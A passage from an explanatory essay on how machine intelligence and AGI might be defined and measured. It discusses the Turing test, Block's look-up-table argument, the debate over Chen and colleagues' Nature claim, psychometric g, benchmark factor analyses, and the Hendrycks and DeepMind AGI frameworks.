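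Some people would credit the pass to whoever wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that engineers could train a model to behave this way without any prompt, and that adapting easily to a role is part of what makes LLMs capable. That is a fair answer about credit, but the score is still not a good measure of intelligence. ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, although the difference is too small to be meaningful, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

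Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks cannot explain why a machine passes, because it has to seem more human than a real person, not just plausible. But the interrogator may not be comparing intelligence. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

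Harder versions of the game might be better evidence. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, but few did either. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. If GPT-4.5 or a later model passed such a test, the result would be harder to attribute to style, but Block's objection applies to tests of any length, with any interrogator.

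### A machine that looks up its replies

Block first makes the behavioural definition as strong as he can. An intelligent person may be unable to answer because of paralysis, or may not want to answer, so the definition should be about what a system has the capacity to do. Human judges are also unreliable, since they may mistake a program like ELIZA for an intelligent one or reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody can define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. On the improved definition, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

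He then describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. The programmers consider every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many words and an hour is a limited time, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might work out what a particular person would say. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
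3. They store all these conversations on tape.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
5. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

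The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block concludes that even all the behaviour a system is capable of does not guarantee intelligence, and that how the system produces its behaviour matters too.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine, and Block himself calculates how many conversations are involved. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences in English. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of conversations is (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

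Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" means "able to reply sensibly to anything", then it must apply to every possible thing with that ability, including things no one could ever make. In the same way, defining "bachelor" as "man who lives alone" would be wrong even if every man who lived alone happened to be unmarried.

This objection works against a definition meant to report what "intelligent" means. It is weaker against one meant, like Carnap's explications, to replace the everyday concept. A researcher could accept that an impossible machine would count as intelligent and keep the behavioural concept because it sorts all the real cases usefully. Block considers this response and replies that nobody had given any reason to expect the behavioural concept to be fruitful. It was reasonable to ask for one, but the imaginary machine can't show whether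 anyone could give one.

The machine also does not show that behaviour is poor evidence. The full table could not exist, so a system that talks sensibly for an hour cannot be using one. Block suggests a more practical variant, which would combine a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's and would only have to do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. How well such a machine could perform is an engineering question.

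Block also answers the complaint that he has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. He describes a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but who is using each grandmaster's moves against the other. Most people would stop admiring the man's chess if they found this out, without thinking they had changed the meaning of "intelligent". We already accept that a performance can mislead us when the intelligence behind it belongs to someone else.

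Block thinks a machine would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely borrowing its makers', if programmers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. A child's intelligence is likewise its own, even though its parents helped to produce it. He also thinks an intelligent system need not work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but have very different psychological mechanisms. In his view, refusing to call them intelligent would be chauvinism. His argument excludes at least one way of producing behaviour but leaves many others open.

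The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. One could therefore redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. This would exclude the giant table, but Block points out that it also gives up the idea that only behaviour counts, because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine.

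*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, defends behaviourism differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. But the difference in behaviour is hard to find, since the machine is designed to reply as sensibly as an intelligent person. A critic could point out that an hour's worth of tape contains nothing for the sixty-first minute. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for a test of any length, and that people have limits too, since none of us could pass a five-hundred-year test.

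John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would find perfectly good. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would not understand it either. Some critics reply that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

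Block argues that the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but he allows that a machine with the right internal processing could be intelligent. Searle rejects a different claim, that running the right program guarantees understanding, and his objection applies however sophisticated the program is. A future computer that reasoned its way to each answer would therefore escape Block's objection but not Searle's.

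### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues published their case that AGI has already arrived as a comment in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (not the Joseph Chen who compared definitions), the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Put in steps, their reasoning is roughly this:

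1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or surpass humans.
2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Today's best LLMs meet that standard, and even exceed what we demand of individual people.
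5. So they have general intelligence.

The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain all the available evidence. A doctor makes the same kind of inference when diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. They are therefore using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and Block's imaginary table does not refute that.

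Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it.

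Critics often say that an intelligent system needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Two Daily Nous readers objected. Daniel Story pointed out that humans also do tasks that involve movement, so a system without a body may fail Chen and colleagues' own definition. They could answer that these tasks aren't cognitive, but that would only settle how to use the word "cognitive". Will Conner raised the more factual worry that general intelligence may require a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, whatever kind of body it has. Hawking is no counterexample, because he grew up able to move and handle things. To answer Conner, researchers would have to find out whether systems that learn without such feedback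 lack abilities that others have.

Another objection is that LLMs lack autonomy, since they usually act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues respond that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner replies that general intelligence might include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that Chen and colleagues assume it doesn't. He has a point, since many human tasks, such as deciding what to investigate next, consist partly of choosing a goal. Researchers can test whether a machine does these tasks well if they are among the tasks used to judge intelligence, and anyone who excludes them needs to explain why.

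Chen and colleagues accept that children learn concepts from few examples while LLMs need vast amounts of data. They say that a chess master who took ten years to get there is just as good at chess as one who took one. That is true of skill at chess, but many people would think the faster learner more intelligent, and Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns. Elisa Freschi, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the gap in data is so large that the child must be recognizing patterns while the LLM relies on sheer quantity. David Duffy replied that nobody denies the gap, but that it doesn't show the two kinds of learning have nothing in common.

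A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that the comparison is too generous to machines, because no human has an LLM's memory, data or energy supply, and a human who did might perform at least as well. The reader likened the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a good objection to treating the scores as a measure of how efficiently a system uses its resources. But Chen and colleagues' definition requires only that the system can do the tasks, and the objection doesn't show that it can't.

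### What the critics deny

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make several objections to the argument. They think AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence under new conditions, and they complain that others have redefined it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes another complaint about what a term means, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also deny that LLMs meet the standard. They say developers train systems on material close to the benchmarks, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different situations. Researchers can test this claim about ability by changing the situations. The claim is about the models of early 2026, and each new model needs its own tests.

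Their most general objection is to inferring intelligence from behaviour, since very different processes can produce similar outputs. Their example is the pigeons that Herrnstein and Loveland trained in the 1960s to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not show that the birds could reason flexibly or transfer what they had learned to anything else.

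Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the pigeons' success at sorting photographs leaves a lot open, but further behaviour could settle much of it. An experimenter who doubts that the pigeons can transfer their learning can set them a different task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' own evidence that LLMs judge news sources differently from people is also partly behavioural, since the models gave confident verdicts where people held back. So they go too far when they say that similar behaviour provides "no insight" into the processes behind it.

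Block's Martians show that a process can differ from ours and still be intelligent. So Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to show that the way LLMs work can't support general intelligence. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which concerns only how well an agent achieves goals in different environments. That definition supports their demand for more varied tests, but it gives them no reason to look beyond behaviour.

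In a comment that appeared on both blogs, the philosopher Tim Maudlin first uses the look-up table to reject the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, since the table could do any task that consists of typing replies. His more interesting objection is to judging people and machines by the same standard. When we see another person solve a problem, we know that she has a human brain and grew up more or less as we did. Those facts are part of our evidence that she solves it in something like the way we would. We know very different things about how engineers built an LLM, and he thinks ignoring them in the name of fairness would be bad reasoning.

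Maudlin compares this with judging whether something in a grocery store is real fruit. A quick look is normally enough, but not if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. If, say, one apple in ten thousand is wax and the wax ones look perfect, an apple that looks real almost certainly is. If half the apples are wax, an apple that looks real has only a fifty-fifty chance of being real.

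This is correct, and it weakens the evidence from the Turing test in particular. Developers train LLMs on vast amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to sound human whether or not they are intelligent. But the point is weaker for tasks where imitation would not be enough. When an LLM helps to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, it has no finished answer to copy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that such results mostly come from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. But human mathematicians recombine techniques too, and one commenter on Leiter Reports thinks that most human work, including science, stays within what people already know. Another commenter points out that it is hard to say what counts as going beyond the training data when that data includes much of the internet.

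Maudlin also says that he would never count a system as intelligent on the basis of its output alone, however good. He takes LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. If the table lacks intelligence, it is because it retrieves a reply that somebody else thought of. To extend that conclusion to LLMs, Maudlin would need to show that they do something relevantly similar.

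In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) agrees with Maudlin that the comparison is unequal but attacks the inference from behaviour to intelligence more directly. We get the concept of intelligence from human minds, and we don't fully understand how they produce behaviour. By contrast, engineers designed LLMs to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci holds that this known mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do. If he is right, intelligence is not the best explanation of an LLM's behaviour, because we can already explain that behaviour without it.

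We can know what engineers trained a system to do without knowing how it does it. An LLM that gets a proof right and one that gets it wrong both predict text, so text prediction can't explain the difference. Leon Bergen makes a similar point in Johnson's article, saying that he and other researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

Even a complete account of a system's mechanism would not rule out intelligence. Vannacci says that to establish AGI we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, people would fail that test, but nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that humans count as intelligent whatever their mechanism is, because they are the original examples. But that would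 leave him without a reason to deny intelligence to a machine merely because we know how it works. Block's case against the look-up table is stronger because it relies on what the mechanism is, not on whether anyone knows it.

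## Intelligence as a common factor in test scores

Psychologists were inferring intelligence from behaviour long before chatbots existed. They give many people many different tests and look for patterns in the scores, rather than relying on one conversation or one impressive result.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared people's ability to tell apart sounds, lights and weights with estimates of their intelligence. Those who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, and he concluded that a single general factor, which he called g, underlay them all. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had difficulty saying what g was but thought it reflected a kind of "mental energy".

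Scores on mental tests almost always correlate positively. A correlation is a number between -1 and 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Later researchers have found the same pattern with other tests, in other populations and in other cultures, according to David Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

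### How one factor summarises many scores

Suppose each person's score on a test is partly due to g and partly due to things that matter only for that test. The test's loading is the correlation between its scores and g. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

Take four tests with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other five correlations follow in the same way:

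| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Puzzles (0.6) | Memory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary (0.8)** | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Arithmetic (0.7)** | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Puzzles (0.6)** | | | 0.30 |

Psychologists work in the other direction, from correlations to loadings, because they can observe only the correlations. To find vocabulary's loading, they multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the loading, 0.8. They can also check whether one factor is enough. If it is, splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations must give the same answer however they choose the pairs. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

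Researchers often use a related summary, the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among people. In the example it captures about 57%, and Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for human tests.

Two memory tests usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g, the common factor, would predict. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major IQ tests now follow, therefore arranges abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

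g is a very useful summary of test scores. Krakauer cites findings that it predicts education, job performance and health, and that the g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. So it doesn't much matter which good set of tests a psychologist uses, but these findings don't establish what g is.

### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was a single cause. Some people have more of whatever g is, and this helps them on every test.

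Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important processes, and the four tests use random samples of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400 and arithmetic 4,900, so they should share about 3,136. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56. The other five correlations also match the table exactly, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

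The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In this account, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an arithmetic lesson. In an example with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus 0.3 times the level of the other. If the levels they would have reached alone are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.55. With more abilities and suitably chosen strengths of influence, mutualism can reproduce the whole table too.

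The correlations between test scores can't show what causes them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. Thomson and van der Maas could accept psychometric g and deny psychological g. Someone who defines intelligence as "whatever makes people do well on all the tests" may be describing a single capacity, many small processes that different tests share, or abilities that strengthened one another as they developed.

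Experiments could distinguish between the theories better than correlations can. Suppose a school trains children in vocabulary for two years. If mutualism is right, their arithmetic scores should gradually rise as well. If Thomson is right, scores should rise only on tests that use the processes the training improved. If a single cause underlies the scores and the training doesn't affect it, only vocabulary should improve. The theories may each be partly true, which would make the results harder to interpret.

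### Taking Boring seriously

In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defended Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure, though it seems to avoid the question. They argued that if mutualism is true, g is an index with no causal role. There is then no point in looking for g in the brain or the genes, and an intelligence score is only a weighted sum of subtest results. On this view, researchers should choose between sums mainly by how well they predict outcomes.

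Statisticians build a cost-of-living index by choosing a basket of goods and adding up the prices. The index summarises those prices and is not a hidden quantity that makes bread and rent more expensive. A different basket would give a different but equally real index, so it makes more sense to ask whether an index is useful for setting pensions than whether it measures the true cost of living.

This defence works only if mutualism, or something like it, is true. If Spearman was right, there is something that tests can measure well or badly, and Boring's definition leaves it out. Whether to accept the definition therefore depends partly on facts about how abilities develop.

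Boring's definition also makes the tests infallible, a complaint Block made about definitions based on the Turing test. Psychologists usually want to allow for mistakes, so they ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Ryan Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people who want an AI system to file their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, and care about its score on a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of that. A system can score well without being able to do the mathematics if, for example, it saw the answers in training.

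Borsboom has proposed that a test is valid for a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Position* (2025) applies this strict standard to AI. A bathroom scale meets the standard because heavier people push the pointer further round. If g is only an index, an IQ test cannot be a valid measure of g by this standard, though it might be a valid measure of vocabulary. This is consistent with the defence of Boring, because a weighted sum can be useful without measuring anything beyond its parts.

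### From people to models

The g factor describes differences in ability among people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no g factor, but people could still be intelligent. A population of machines could likewise be intelligent without a g factor.

A general factor in test scores does not imply that the things tested have general intelligence. Pocket calculators made between 1970 and 2000 would probably yield a strong general factor on tests of addition, square roots and logarithms, because the later ones were better at all three.

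Krakauer gives several reasons for caution about a common factor in LLM test scores. Psychologists sample people from a natural population, but engineers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Early models therefore do badly on almost every test and later ones do well, which raises all the correlations between tests. Many models also share much of their training data, and companies tune them to do well on the benchmarks that researchers later analyse.

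The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three, which *ADELE technical blog* describes as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a dominant general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The factor scored 0.94 on one common measure of strength, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for people.

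Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their benchmarks resembled one another more than the parts of an IQ test do, and they thought true AGI should show up on spatial as well as verbal tests. As Krakauer explains, they saw a resemblance to crystallized intelligence, which is what a person has learned, and little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

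Newer work mostly finds one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The models may have a general capability, or, as the same study warns, many benchmarks may measure the same thing. If half the tests in an exam are spelling tests, spelling will look like a general factor. According to *ADELE technical blog*, factor analysis can reveal the structure of abilities only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people, and machines may need different ones.

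For the 19 models with scores on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variation. To try to remove the effect of progress over time, he estimated the score to expect for each model's release date and analysed only how far the model was above or below it. One component still captured 77% of the variation, so models that score higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. Progress over time explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

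Krakauer also claims that models are becoming more specialized, even though their scores share a general factor. One component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. As he admits, the later group contains only four models, which is too few to establish a change.

Another part of his evidence is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general component, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with an average of -0.24, and takes this as a sign that the general factor had been masking specialized abilities. But the five benchmarks load almost equally on that component, so subtracting it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others,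 and the average correlation has to be near -0.25 even if no model specializes in anything. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Two hard reasoning benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, still correlate positively with each other, as do two easier ones that test school arithmetic and short programs.

Kearns worries that the general factor may be little more than a stand-in for an LLM's size, the number of adjustable values inside it, because size predicts scores so well. In his statistical model, size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. He reports that this model removes the dominant factor, fits the data more economically and predicts scores on new benchmarks better than existing methods based on size.

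His result is consistent with large models having a general ability. Size could affect scores by producing one, much as good nutrition could raise a child's test scores by improving memory. Researchers could investigate this by comparing models of the same size trained differently. If those that do better at mathematics also do better at law and programming, size cannot be the whole explanation.

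### One scale for many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics. It cites this agreement as the reason for combining them in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on one scale. It also warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

Averaging the scores would not work, because hardly any model has taken every benchmark. Old models scored nothing on the hardest tests, and new ones get nearly everything right on the easiest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a method from educational testing, which compares pupils who sat different exams. They assume that

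score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts scores of about 79% for GPT-5 and 31% for GPT-4. The researchers start with only the scores, 1,324 from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and use a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce them. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

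The test scores alone don't fix the scale, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that even the differences between models are meaningful, because no existing measure guarantees that each extra point represents the same amount of improvement. His objection matters much more for claims that progress is speeding up than for claims about which of two models is better.

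Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that capability is a single quantity, though they say that this is "of course not the case". Their predictions are good for most benchmarks with plenty of data, but the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted with images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, much smaller component that separates models good at acting on a computer from models good at vision and mathematics.

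Two models with the same rating can therefore have different strengths. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares two models that users rated 1322 and 1316 and finds that their skills differ substantially. A single scale also leaves out whatever its benchmarks do not test. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for agents. None of these groups is devoted to learning something and remembering it days later.

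### Ten human abilities with equal weights

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, base their definition on human abilities rather than existing benchmarks. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They specify these abilities using the CHC theory. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes. They divide what remains into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an AI's total score.

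| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

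Each ability has narrower parts. GPT-5 gets 7% for reasoning because it has full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for finding general rules from examples, and none for adapting to feedback when nobody states the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for companies to train their systems for the test, but two careful assessors may give the same system different totals.

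GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since the system has to relearn the context in every conversation. Engineers can work around the problem by giving a model a search tool or a very long text to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality.

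They also admit that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory. Equal weights are a choice, and so is adding the scores together. Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much depends on the second choice. A system that scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another has an average of 50. Its geometric mean, the square root of 80 × 20, is only 40. Its harmonic mean, which punishes weakness more severely, is 32. All three are special cases of one formula for n scores:

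M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the generalised mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati computes the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average. This lowers GPT-5's score from a starting total of 58 to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

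These numbers depend heavily on how zero scores are treated, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using 1% instead would give about 39, although the difference between no memory and 1% of human memory is hardly noticeable. He supports his figure of 24 by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10–18% on a difficult puzzle benchmark. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so they can be close by coincidence.

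Fourati counts weak abilities more because they can hold back the strong ones, as a weak component limits an engine. That is plausible for memory in a system that has to carry out a project for months, but it is less plausible that every ability on the list works this way. A deaf professor who lacks auditory processing could score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and the geometric mean of her scores would be zero, but nobody would conclude that she has no general intelligence. Whether an ability is a bottleneck depends on the task and on whether there is another way to do it. A formula for combining scores can't settle that in advance, but researchers can investigate it one ability at a time.

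### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

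Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities has no separate category for attention or metacognition, and DeepMind's has none for mathematics or speed. DeepMind's researchers leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware, though they think evaluators should measure it separately. Both groups drew on decades of research into human thinking but divided it up differently, which suggests that the research is compatible with more than one list.

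DeepMind's protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten results form a profile, with no overall total.

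The human sample is the main advance on Hendrycks and colleagues, because it turns "well-educated adult" into a group of people researchers can test. But DeepMind has so far presented profiles only for imaginary systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the faculties that most lacked good ones: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

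Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most of the people in the sample would have significant weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The positive correlations that Spearman discovered raise that proportion, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine that met the standard would be more evenly capable than a typical adult, so failing it is poor evidence that a machine falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

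### Do the tests measure what they name?

Human tests may not measure the same thing in a machine. Repeating a list of digits tests working memory in people because they have to hold the digits in mind after hearing them. An LLM receives the digits as text and can refer back to them at every step of its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 full marks for working memory with text, but it could get them without anything much like human working memory. *Position* concludes that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones.

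That goes too far if the aim is only to find out whether a machine can do what people can do, since a machine that repeats digits can do that task. But the objection does count against using the score as evidence of a more general ability, and both frameworks are supposed to measure general abilities.

DeepMind's version of the problem is harder to avoid. Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, but they also want each task to isolate one faculty. A task isolates attention in people because of how people do it, and a machine might do the same task by relying on memory. Evaluators therefore can't know that a task isolates attention in a machine without learning something about how the machine works. Burnell and colleagues correctly list construct validity as a source of uncertainty, but listing it doesn't tell evaluators how to reduce it.

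The two groups also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools and its harness (the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test). A model that saves notes to a file could then score well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to call the file a contortion. The two groups could agree on exactly what the model does with its notes and still disagree about whether it has a good memory. Aguilera Briones points out that CHC theory specifies the list of abilities, but evaluators must still decide on memory conditions, weights and how to adapt the tests.

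Other parts of construct validity are easier to check. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. Existing benchmarks barely meet this standard, since Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Scores should also stay the same when evaluators change something irrelevant, but Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores considerably.

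A good measure should also predict something beyond itself. Hendrycks and colleagues published totals for only two models, which is far too few to test this, and they don't claim that the totals predict which jobs AI can do. Burnell and colleagues go further and predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If researchers found a system that was very poor at metacognition but did all those tasks well, they would have a reason to take metacognition off the list.

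Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible or cruel to run on people. They could give one copy of a model a working long-term memory, leave another unchanged, and test both. If only the scores on memory tests rise, those tests probably do measure memory. If mathematics and planning scores rise too, either poor memory was limiting those abilities or the tests of them were partly tests of memory. To find out which, researchers could repeat the mathematics and planning tests with everything the model needs to remember written in the question.

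## Intelligence as success at reaching goals in many environments

A test built from a list of human abilities leaves out whatever people can't do, and someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid both problems in *Universal Intelligence*. They informally defined intelligence as what "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this definition into a formula for comparing any two agents. They called the result universal intelligence.

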